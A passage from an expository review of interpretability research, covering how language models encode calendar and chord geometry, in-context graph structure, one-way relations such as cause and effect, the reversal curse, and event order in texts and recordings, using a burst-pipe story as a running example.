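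where K depends only on the gap between the two preferred times. So a hidden variable, the time of year, produces the symmetry that the earlier argument had to assume. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries, so in a large vocabulary it hardly affects the leading patterns.

In a smaller test that supports this, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, even with the months' links to each other still deleted. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore it. The result depends on compression, because vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the deleted entries as well.

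### Chords and stars

The shifts that move every month forward by the same interval form a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the account to groups in general in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026). They assume that applying the same transformation g to two words leaves their association unchanged, M_(gx, gy) = M_(x, y). They prove that the embedding's coordinates then come from the group's irreducible representations, which are roughly its simplest independent patterns. These are sines and cosines for shifts round the calendar, and spherical harmonics, the corresponding waves on a sphere's surface, for rotations of a sphere.

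One test used the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing or inverting the chords left their co-occurrence statistics roughly unchanged (R² = 0.82), and the theory then predicted the chords' positions in the leading plane with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In that plane, the chords form the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to show how keys are related.

For the other new test, Storan and colleagues reanalysed activations from earlier research, which had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. They also found the higher harmonics, in the predicted order, in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the best-matching directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true positions, compared with 0.12 for shuffled names.

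Co-occurrence counts from four old star guides gave a weaker match, 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled names. The researchers picked these four out of 24 astronomy books because nearby objects tended to co-occur in them, which accounts for part of the match. A general Wikipedia sample 130 times as large showed no such tendency. If word statistics explain the sphere in Mistral, they presumably come from a rather small genre. Storan and colleagues accept that many families of words will have no such symmetry. They also accept that the proofs cover only word embeddings, so applying the theorems to transformers rests on observation.

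### Geometry set by the prompt

Training text doesn't completely determine the geometry, because a prompt can give familiar words a new arrangement. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a grid. They listed the words visited by a random walk between neighbours and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B. As the list grew longer, the words' average activations came to form the same grid.

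To measure this, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖², where h_i is the average activation for word i and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word. They also prove that if the activations minimise the energy without all collapsing to one point, their first two principal components are the slowest waves on the graph. For a ring, these are again a sine and a cosine.

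This is consistent with the statistical account, because neighbours co-occur in the text of a random walk, and Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model computes co-occurrence statistics within the prompt. Their calculation for a grid gives the accurate centre and distorted edges that Park and colleagues had observed. Park and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the distortion, which is that the walk visits the edges less often.

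They also tried weekdays in a scrambled ring. Given enough context, the model followed the new order in its answers, but the calendar ring still occupied the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. In *Context Is King* (July 2026), David and Fomin found a much stronger effect when they stated the new order as a rule, with no examples. For each weekday, they averaged the activation at the last token of the prompt over many questions, then correlated the distances between these averages with the number of steps between the days in each order. In Gemma 4 31B, the correlation was 0.87 for the stated order and −0.03 for the calendar order.

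When a rule arranged the same seven days as a family tree, the ring disappeared and the activations were ordered by depth in the tree, with a correlation of 0.67. Relabelling the points on a stored circle could not produce this change. However, the activations at the weekday's own token still followed calendar order, and the stated order replaced it only by the end of the sentence. The model therefore keeps the learned circle at one position in the sentence and builds a different structure at another, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

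David and Fomin also replaced the activation of the weekday in the question with that of another day. Gemma then always answered with the day that follows the replacement day, in the stated order under the new rule and in calendar order without it. The answer therefore depends on the day that the activation represents and on which rule applies. As David and Fomin acknowledge, this does not show that the answer depends on the ring, because the model could look up the next day in the prompt's list.

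Without written reasoning, Gemma was always right about one step in the stated order, but only 57% right on average over one to six steps. In calendar order it stayed near perfect. This suggests that Gemma could not rotate round the new circle, since rotation should not make several steps so much harder than one.

Smaller models did worse. Llama-3.1-8B did not build the stated order, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the calendar order. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models in the random-walk task could form the right geometry but often could not use it flexibly.

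### Does a statistical origin rule out understanding?

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn superficial statistics or representations that reflect the real world, and saw their maps as evidence for the second. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) disputes this. Using the same places and historical figures, Barenholtz replaced the language model's activations with the average of fixed word vectors for each name. Linear probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

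Llama-2 does considerably better, with R² around 0.9 for places. But Barenholtz found that most of the advantage of the smaller Llama-2 and a Pythia model came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every representation did poorly at ordering places within a country and people within a century. Much of the remaining gap came from identifying which person or place a name refers to. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people and places that share a name, matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death.

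On this reading, the map inside a language model summarizes which words tend to occur together, and recovering it with a probe is not evidence of anything more. The result about countries is probably the hardest to explain for those who think the model has more than this summary, because a map should also order places within a country.

On the opposite reading, these statistics have this shape because of the world the text describes. "Ski" goes with "December" because of winter. A model that recovers the order of the months from words like "ski" and "beach" has found the variable that shaped the text, the time of year, and it is hard to say what else learning about the seasons from text would involve. Karkada and colleagues lean towards this reading. They describe a text-only model's arrangement of colours on a colour wheel as a form of perceptual grounding, and they stress that models use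 such shapes in their computations.

A statistical origin is not by itself evidence against understanding, since people also learn from text where places they have never visited are. But it does mean that a successful probe doesn't show that a transformer has a model of the world, at least until fixed word vectors have failed at the same task. Fixed vectors can't rearrange the weekdays when a prompt changes their order, and Barenholtz's argument doesn't cover experiments that intervene on activations. Those experiments, such as the ones on weekday arithmetic, are now better evidence than successful probes that models do more than associate words.

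The statistics can't show which of two things caused the other. M_ij always equals M_ji, so the association between "burst" and "wet" is the same in both directions.

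## How a one-way relation can be stored

A burst pipe causes a wet floor, not the other way around. Neither distance nor cosine similarity can express this direction, because both are the same from a to b as from b to a.

Suppose a model places the burst, the wet floor and the slip at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Placing them at 2, 1 and 0 would give exactly the same distances, with the slip now at the start. In general, distances determine an arrangement of points only up to shifts, rotations and reflections, and a reflection can reverse a line. The word vectors of the previous section have the same freedom. For any rotation or reflection Q,

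(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ,

so the vectors fit the co-occurrence counts equally well with the years running backwards. It follows that the shape of the curve for years doesn't settle which end is the past. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes got the direction right because the training labels supplied it.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) proves a similar result for attention. If swapping the rows and columns of an attention matrix doesn't change a measure, such as the matrix's singular values, that measure cannot show which token attends to which.

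However, a model can use more than distances. Its later layers receive the activations themselves, and their weights can treat one end of a line as early and the other as late, so the direction depends on both the activations and the weights. A network could represent direction this way using a position along an axis, a map for each relation, or an asymmetric attention score. Two additions to Dana's story help to compare these methods: the church clock struck three just before the pipe burst, and the burst also made an upstairs tap run dry.

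### A position along an axis

The simplest method gives each event one number, w·h, where h is its activation and w is a fixed direction. Event a comes before event b if w·(h_b − h_a) is positive, and swapping the events flips the sign. For example, the clock could be at 0, the burst at 1, the floor and the tap at 2, and the slip at 3. These numbers put the events in order, but they don't distinguish an event's causes from other events that came before it.

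Reading the axis as "causes" instead of "comes before" doesn't work either. The dry tap didn't cause the wet floor or the slip, and neither of them caused it, so it would have to share a position with both. But the wet floor caused the slip, so those two need different positions.

A second axis solves this problem. Suppose a counts as a cause of b only if a is lower on both axes, and the burst is at (0, 0), the floor at (1, 2), the slip at (2, 3), the tap at (3, 1) and the clock at (−1, 4). These positions give the correct causal relation for every pair. The scheme still can't express that the burst made Dana slip only by wetting the floor, because the burst is below the slip in the same way as it is below the floor.

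### Intervals with a sign

Transformers can compute the signed difference between two positions. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models prompts about a conference that runs, for example, between January 13 and March 13, "the same time as between May 13 and". The model has to continue the sentence with the right month, here July. For months A, B and C, the answer is C + (B − A), counting round the calendar. A model that had only the size of the gap couldn't choose between July and March. It would be right at most 55% of the time, since only a gap of six months gives the same answer in both directions. Llama-3.1-8B's first choice was right 62% of the time, slightly above that limit.

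Arora and colleagues varied the three months independently and split the activation φ at the last token into parts:

φ = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC.

Here μ is the average over all prompts, and h_A is the further effect of the first month alone. h_AB is the joint effect of the first two months beyond their separate effects, calculated by averaging φ over C and subtracting μ, h_A and h_B. h_ABC is the remainder.

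In Llama's middle layers, h_AB depended mainly on the interval B − A. From about layer 18, h_ABC depended mainly on the answer D. Subtracting h_AB around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, as did subtracting h_ABC at layer 18 and later. Replacing the average vector for one interval with the vector for a longer one shifted the predicted month to match. The h_AB terms from prompts about hours also worked in prompts about months.

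The terms h_BC and h_CA were also neatly organised by their own differences, but removing them barely changed the answers. Control experiments suggested that this organisation can arise just from the months appearing together in a prompt. So a signed interval can be clearly present in the activations without the model using it. The tasks also had exact answers on a cycle, and Arora and colleagues leave relations without such arithmetic for later work. Cause and effect is one of these, since adding an interval to "burst" cannot give "wet floor".

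### A map from one thing to another

A model could instead have a function for each relation that turns a representation of the first item into a representation of the second. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for functions of the form

R(s) = W_r s + b_r.

For the relation "plays the instrument", s is the activation at the end of "Miles Davis" in an intermediate layer, and R(s) should approximate the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The researchers estimated this function without training it. They measured how small changes in s changed the final activation in eight examples, averaged the results, and scaled up W_r because the raw estimates were too small.

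They tested 47 relations on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using only facts it already got right. For 48% of the relations, the function gave the model's own answer for most subjects. It failed badly for others. No linear method they tried matched more than 6% of the model's answers about who runs a company, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies.

To test whether the model uses such a map, they inverted it. If o is the output for trumpet and o′ the output for guitar, adding W_r⁻¹(o′ − o) to the activation for Miles Davis should make the model produce "guitar". For the relations they examined in detail, this worked about as well as inserting the activation for an actual guitarist.

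Hernandez and colleagues also tried a plain shift, s + b, which did worse, probably partly because a shift can't send two different subjects to the same object, such as two people who both play the trumpet. Different causes can also share an effect, as when a burst pipe and an upset bucket both lead to a wet floor. For an exact linear map this requires W(pipe − bucket) = 0, so W discards the difference between the two causes and has no true inverse. The map therefore runs from cause to effect, and the specific cause can't be recovered from its output. Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse for their edits.

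A cause with two effects is harder to store this way. R(burst) is a single vector, so it would have to make both "wet floor" and "dry tap" likely, or the model would need two maps. A model could also have one map for "causes" and another for "comes before", and connect the clock to the burst only through the second. It is unknown whether any model does this. The relations in the study are mostly attributes, such as a person's instrument or a fruit's colour, and "plays the instrument" is just as one-way as "causes".

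### An asymmetric attention score

Attention compares two activations directly. Apart from scaling, the score that a token with activation x gives to a token with activation y is xᵀWy, where the matrix W combines the query and key maps. Any such matrix splits into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

W = S + T, with S = ½(W + Wᵀ) and T = ½(W − Wᵀ).

Swapping x and y leaves the contribution of S unchanged and flips the sign of the contribution of T. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) states that scores are the same in both directions for every input exactly when T is zero, and that they flip sign for every input when x and y are swapped exactly when S is zero.

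For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and let W have rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Then Wb = (1, 0), so aᵀWb = 1, while Wa = (0, −1), so bᵀWa = −1. The distance between a and b is the same both ways, so the direction comes entirely from W.

A causal arrow needs a score of 1 from a to b and 0 from b to a. Averaging the antisymmetric matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the symmetric matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives these scores, in a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Half of this matrix's squared size comes from its symmetric part and half from its antisymmetric part.

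With more dimensions, the same method can store a whole graph. Each event in Dana's story gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and W has a 1 wherever the row's event directly causes the column's event. The table compares the resulting scores with the positions on the single time axis.

| Pair | Relation in the story | Difference in position | Score from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, burst | Earlier only | 1 | 0 |
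| Burst, wet floor | Direct cause | 1 | 1 |
| Burst, dry tap | Direct cause | 1 | 1 |
| Burst, slip | Cause through the floor | 2 | 0 |
| Wet floor, dry tap | Two effects of the burst | 0 | 0 |
| Dry tap, slip | Earlier only | 1 | 0 |

The score picks out only direct causes. Linking the burst to the slip takes two steps, from burst to floor and from floor to slip, which a transformer could do in successive layers. Real heads are more limited than this example because their narrow query and key maps restrict W to a rank of at most 64 to 128 in typical models.

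Because of the causal mask, the later of two tokens always supplies the query. In Dana's story, "burst" comes after "wet", so a head would have to attend from the cause back to the effect. If the story began with the pipe, the head would have to attend from the effect back to the cause. The mask makes attention run in one direction even when W is symmetric, so an asymmetric attention pattern is not evidence that W is asymmetric.

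Mehta (2025) argues in *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* that separate queries and keys are the natural extension of symmetric co-occurrence counts to directional relations. This gives a theoretical reason to expect asymmetry, which researchers can check for in trained models.

### Asymmetry in trained models

Saponati, Sager and colleagues worked out how training changes W in *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025). When a model learns to predict token i from token j, the update adds a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ, where x_i and x_j are the tokens' activations. A model like BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, also learns to predict j from i. This adds roughly the transpose, so the total is nearly symmetric. A model that predicts only the next token gets the update in only one direction.

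They compared many trained models, including members of the BERT, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The models trained with context on both sides of a token had more symmetric matrices, as predicted, and the next-token models scored higher on a measure of directionality. This measure compares the number and size of unusually large columns and rows in W. Large columns mean that the attention score depends heavily on a few features of the token receiving attention, whatever the other token is. The measure therefore has little to do with relations such as "before" or "causes".

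O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, measured the symmetric share, ‖S‖²/‖W‖², of all 9,512 attention heads in fourteen next-token models. For random query and key maps, this share is almost exactly one half. In each model, between 76% and 99% of the heads were above that baseline, so next-token models also lean towards symmetry, even if less than BERT does.

Both results can be true, since Saponati and colleagues compare two kinds of model and O'Desky compares heads with chance. O'Desky's result also doesn't rule out one-way links, because the link from a to b worked out above has a symmetric share of one half, the same as chance. Overall shares like these are little help in studying particular relations. To study cause and effect, one would have to find a head whose antisymmetric part separates causes from effects, remove that part, and see which of the model's answers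 change.

### Facts that models recall in one direction

Models' behaviour gives stronger evidence that they store some links in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked who composed the work, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, it gave the right name 0.0% of the time and assigned it no higher probability than a random name. Adding paraphrases, and other facts stated in both orders, didn't help.

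"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This test is less clean, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. The failure concerns facts stored in the weights, since models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

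*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) traces the failure in simplified transformers to asymmetric weights. Strengthening the link from A to B doesn't necessarily strengthen the link from B to A. The paper also finds that the links aren't transitive, so a model that learns A to B and B to C doesn't get from A to C unless it writes out the intermediate step. By analogy, a model that had learned separately that bursts make floors wet and that wet floors make people slip might not connect bursts with slipping.

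Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the problem:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, where Llama scored 0%.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also trained models on reversed text, keeping names intact, and greatly improved reverse recall.
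- *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) keeps next-token prediction and changes only the training data.

So the reversal curse comes from the training method, and transformers can avoid it. But a model that avoids it may not store a single fact that it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words. On facts about invented celebrities, reverse accuracy rose from near zero to 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, but it was 0% when training never required the model to predict the name.

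In both models, the activation for a reversed fact remained far from the activation for the original. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, though a nonlinear link remains possible. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) finds more sharing in models that fill in masked words in any order. In its one-layer analysis, the same parameters store the evidence for both directions.

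One-way recall falls far short of causal knowledge. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer" states an identity, which has no direction in the world, so the direction of the link in the weights can only come from the wording. Causal facts can also be worded in either order. "A pipe burst and the floor got wet" trains a link from cause to effect, while "The floor was wet because a pipe had burst" trains one from effect to cause. A sentence about the clock striking three before the pipe burst trains a link between events that have no causal relation.

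Someone who understands burst pipes can infer a wet floor from a burst pipe and a burst pipe from a wet floor, and also knows that mopping the floor won't mend the pipe. An experimenter could teach a model new causal facts, half of them worded with the effect first, and then ask what changing the cause or the effect would do. If the model's answers depended on which was mentioned first, it would have learned only the order of the words.

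## The order of events within a text

Dana's story says only that the pipe burst "in the night", so a model has to work out from the text when this happened relative to everything else. The easiest clue is where the story mentions it. Narratologists distinguish the *fabula*, the events in the order they happen, from the *syuzhet*, the events selected for the narration, in whatever order the author tells them. *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (2021) gives both definitions.

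Texts usually tell events in the order they happened. *Go Back in Time* (2022) reports that this was true of 60–70% of pairs of neighbouring events in human writing, and of more than 80% in stories by the language models it tested. A model that treated position in the text as position in time would therefore be right more often than not.

### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed account of how a model computes with position is about line breaks. Many emails and source files break every line before a fixed width, so a model of such text has to predict a break when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their company, Anthropic, does this. The model has to count the characters since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length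 of the next word. It also has to learn how long each token is, because its input doesn't include token lengths.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a curve that twists like a helix, even though a linear probe early in the model recovers the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace substantially impaired the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

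The curve is useful because attention compares activations with a dot product. If a count i and a width k were positions on a line, their product would keep rising as either number grew, with no peak where the two matched. Suppose instead that they lie on an arc, at angles θi and θk. An attention head can rotate the counts by θε before comparing them with the widths, and the score becomes

cos(θ(i + ε − k)) = cos θε cos θ(i − k) − sin θε sin θ(i − k).

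The score is highest when k = i + ε, so the head responds most when the line has ε characters left. The two terms on the right are the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the score. The antisymmetric part lets the head distinguish a count just short of the width from one just past it.

The real curve is more complicated than an arc, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. The directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before a head applied its query and key maps, and close to 1 afterwards for pairs separated by the head's offset. One head alone could not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

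The mechanism also appears in Llama-3.1-70B. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the model to write sentences of a given number of words. They found three attention heads whose combined output grows as the end approaches, and current positions and target lengths lie on matching curves. When they inserted the activations for a shorter target, the model became more likely to end the sentence sooner. The same heads also respond near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and haiku. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) proposes a helix-like curve as a target for training Llama-3.1-8B to break lines better.

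A model with this mechanism could compare the positions of two events in a story just as it compares a count with a width, but the comparison would show only which event the story mentions first.

### Which passage came first

Ordering events that are far apart in a text requires memory of where each one appeared. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, gave two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, all of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, then asked each which of two 50-word passages came first in the book. They asked the same kind of question of 97 people who had finished the novel within the past 30 days.

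People were near chance on passages close together and improved as the distance grew. The models followed the same pattern and reached at least 70% accuracy on passages far apart. The smaller model's accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's at any distance.

A reader could work out the order of passages in a novel by remembering roughly when each one came, or by reasoning from the plot, since an inquest has to follow a death. To find out which method the models used, Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences and asked about the shuffled order. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models weren't relying mainly on the plot.

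The researchers next looked for a time signal in each attention head. As the model first read a passage, they averaged the head's value vectors, which hold the information it can copy from each token. When the passage reappeared in the question, they averaged the head's output over it. To find a direction for time that had nothing to do with content, they used a document of 60,000 random nouns and took the direction along which these averages varied most. Projecting passages from other documents onto that direction puts them in an order, and the temporal score is the rank correlation between that order and the true one:

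τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A perfect order scores 1 and a random one about 0. Each head gets an encoding score, computed from its value vectors, and a retrieval score, computed from its output at the question. A high retrieval score alone could mean that the head received the time information from an earlier layer. Pink and colleagues therefore defined a temporal reinstatement score, which is high only if the direction found at retrieval also orders the value vectors that the head stored when the model first processed the text.

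One attention head scored far above the rest in each model. In the smaller model, it was head 11 in layer 8, which gave 64% of its attention at the question to the original occurrences of the passages. The time code survived when Llama's built-in position signal was switched off, and an untrained model had little of it, so the code isn't just that signal.

To test whether the models use the code, the researchers subtracted the time direction from the head's output while the model processed the two passages in the question. Accuracy fell by 10–15%, to near chance on average, and no other head in the smaller model had as large an effect. Strengthening the component by a factor of 1.75 instead raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%. Removing the corresponding head in Mistral-7B, with a much shorter text, lowered accuracy from 0.60 to 0.50.

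This is good evidence of use, at least for long texts. In a preliminary test, the smaller Llama model put four passages in order. Removing the head cut the rank correlation from 0.31 to 0.11 when the text was 25,000 words long, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 when it was 500 words long. Other parts of the model seem to do most of the ordering in short texts such as Dana's story, which is fourteen words long.

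### Reinstatement in people

The idea of reinstatement comes from research on human episodic memory, the memory for particular experiences. Pink and colleagues trace the idea of an explicit time signal partly to a theory that Marc Howard and Michael Kahana proposed in 2002. In that theory, a slowly changing mental context accompanies everything a person experiences. In simplified form,

c_t = ρc_(t−1) + βx_t,

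where x_t is what the current event contributes, β sets its weight, and ρ, which is less than 1, sets how slowly older contributions fade. Each event becomes linked to the context of its moment. Remembering the event brings back that context, which resembles the contexts of neighbouring events and so helps the person recall them too.

The Llama head does something similar when it retrieves the time code that accompanied a passage, but the code is simpler than the human context. A person's context is made of recent experience, whereas the head's time direction works on both random nouns and a parliamentary debate. Positions along that direction give the order of two events immediately. The similarity of two contexts indicates only how close together the events were, so a person would have to compare both contexts with something else, such as the present context, to tell which event came first.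 Pink and colleagues didn't test whether reinstating the code makes a model more likely to recall neighbouring passages, which is one of the main effects that Howard and Kahana wanted to explain.

The matching accuracy curves are weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism, because any noisy estimate of position gives better answers for passages further apart. No human participants read the shuffled novel, so people may have relied on the plot where the models did not.

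### Two timers at once

A text can also require a model to track several elapsed times at once, such as how long ago the speaker changed and how long ago the subject did. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, built documents of 48 short sentences that switch language between English and German every three sentences and topic between houses and fields every four. Each document has two timers, which count the sentences since the last change of language and the last change of topic. If the text switched to fields in the previous sentence and to German in the current one, the topic timer is at 1 and the language timer is at 0.

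Zhang and Marin-Llobet took the activation at the end of each sentence from the middle layer of ten models and removed gradual trends over the document. They then averaged the activations for each value of one timer (0, 1 and 2), which gave three points that define a plane. They ablated the whole plane, rather than a single direction, and trained a new decoder on what was left, using different documents from those that defined the plane. The table gives the decoder's average accuracy, where chance is 33.3%.

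| Timer | Nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Removing the language plane eliminated 84% of the language decoder's advantage over chance, while removing the topic plane eliminated 1.6%. The topic timer showed the same pattern, although it was harder to decode even before any plane was removed. The decoders could also distinguish one sentence since a switch from two, so they weren't merely detecting the switches.

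The planes still overlap. Their closest directions are 54° apart on average, compared with 80° for unrelated planes, and a decoder restricted to the topic plane recovers some of the language timer. Removing the topic plane does little harm because the rest of the activation still contains the information. The two timers also combine almost additively. The sum of one contribution from each accounted for 81% of the variation among average activations in held-out documents.

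It is less clear whether the models use these planes. All ten gave a language switch a higher probability when one was due under the schedule, so they use some information about timing. But shifting an activation from "one sentence since the switch" to "two sentences" had no consistent effect on the predictions, though it reliably changed the decoder's output. Zhang and Marin-Llobet tried this at only one token and one layer, and the model may well store the count elsewhere too.

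### Before and after in a recording

With audio language models, which take a recording and a written question, researchers can change the order of events without changing a word. Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, made pairs of ten-second recordings with the same background and the same two sounds in opposite orders. They asked three models whether one sound, such as footsteps, came before or after the other, such as a vacuum cleaner. Then they used activation patching, replacing some of the activations for one recording with those for the other in the pair, and measured what share of the difference between the two runs each swap carried over.

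In early layers, only swapping the audio activations had much effect. In a range of middle layers, swapping just the activations of the question tokens that name the sounds changed the answer substantially. In later layers, the effect moved to the last token before the answer. The model therefore attaches a time to the word "footsteps" before it compares the two sounds.

That time is only approximate. In 30-second recordings, a small neural network trained to estimate the midpoint of a sound from the name's activation was off by about 3.5 to 4 seconds, even for kinds of sound left out of its training. Always guessing the middle of the recording would be off by 7.5 seconds on average if the sounds were evenly spread. The average activations for successive times form a curve whose ends point in roughly opposite directions. In recordings of varying length, a sound's position on this curve depends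 more on the fraction of the recording that has passed than on the number of seconds.

Primus and Widmer then shifted the activations of the queried sound's name along this curve, using recordings of real households. Depending on the model, the shift flipped 71–84% of the answers that had disagreed with its direction. When they asked the models at which second a sound began, the same shift had no consistent effect. The models seem to use the curve for before-and-after questions and something more precise for exact times.

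### Flashbacks

None of these experiments separates the order in which a narrative tells events from the order in which they happen. Line positions and language switches are facts about the text itself. A detective novel explains the murder near the end, describing things that happened near the beginning, but Pink and colleagues asked only where passages appeared in the book. Primus and Widmer come closest, because their question always names the same sound first, regardless of which sound comes first in the recording. However, the recording still presents the sounds in the order they happen, so a model could answer from their position in its input.

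There is some evidence that models organise what they read by the order in which the text presents it. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) measured and edited the internal state that a question produces before the model answers. It concludes that models locate stated facts by order of mention, using addresses shared across contexts.

Ordinary stories sometimes tell events in a different order from the one in which they happened. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used such stories to test models' answers, but did not examine their activations. They wrote 360 passages, most of them about life in Bangladesh, and asked five models how every pair of events was related in time. When one event happened before the other, the later event appeared first in the passage 23.9% of the time. Counting only answers in the required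 format, the best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, classified 75.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 59.4% for always answering "before".

The models did worst on flashbacks in which both the passage and the accompanying list of events put the later event first. The list followed the passage's order for 93.3% of pairs, so it is hard to tell which of the two orders caused the errors. *Burn After Reading* (2025) found a related bias in models that process sequences of images: the models handled a statement better when it mentioned the events in the same order as the images.

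Models can therefore at least sometimes recover the order in which events happened, but it isn't known whether they represent it separately from the order in which the text presents them. A model might store only the order of presentation and use words like "had" to work out the order of events when it answers.

### A test with the pipe and the clock

Dana's story mentions the wet floor before the burst pipe that caused it, but a model could put these two events in order just by knowing that burst pipes make floors wet. A test with only four short stories can avoid this problem by using the church clock, because its striking has no causal connection with the pipe.

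| Story | Told first | Happened first |
|---|---|---|
| A. The clock struck three. Then the pipe burst. | Clock | Clock |
| B. The clock struck three. The pipe had already burst. | Clock | Pipe |
| C. The pipe burst. Then the clock struck three. | Pipe | Pipe |
| D. The pipe burst. The clock had already struck three. | Pipe | Clock |

A linear probe trained to identify which event happened first has to separate A and D from B and C. Neither the order in which the story tells the events nor the choice between "then" and "had already" is enough on its own, because A and D differ in both. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so it would be at chance if they held these two facts only as separate features. Success would mean that the model had combined the two facts to represent which event happened first. The experimenter should also test the probe on wordings it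 wasn't trained on, such as "earlier that night".

The activations at "The clock struck three" are identical in A and B, so the experimenter should look at later tokens. She could follow each story with "Did the pipe burst before or after the clock struck?" and, like Primus and Widmer, swap the activations at the words that name the two events in the question.

If those activations encode the order in which the events happened, swapping them between A and B should reverse the answer, and swapping them between A and D should not change it. If they encode the order in which the text presents the events, and the model corrects for "had already" afterwards, the swap between A and B should change nothing, because both present the events in the same order, and the swap between A and D should reverse the answer.

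The activations might also carry only the answer, "before" or "after". To check this, the experimenter could ask the model whether the clock struck before or after the pipe burst in story B. The right answer is "after", as it is for the original question about story A. She would then take the activations for each event from the story B run and insert them at the matching word in the original question about story A. The model should still answer "after" if the activations carry only the answer, but should switch to "before" if they carry the order in which the events happened.

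## Changing states in board games, mazes and hidden processes

Dana's story doesn't say how much water was on the floor or whether the lights were on, so nobody can check a model's representation of the kitchen against the full facts. In a board game, the facts are complete. The state s is the position on the board, and a rule δ gives the next state from the present state and the move a:

s(t+1) = δ(s(t), a(t)).

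A model could represent the state after every move without representing δ, so it is worth looking for the two separately.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained eight-layer transformers, called Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules.

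One model learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The random-game model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check that the models hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the random training set. A model trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02%.

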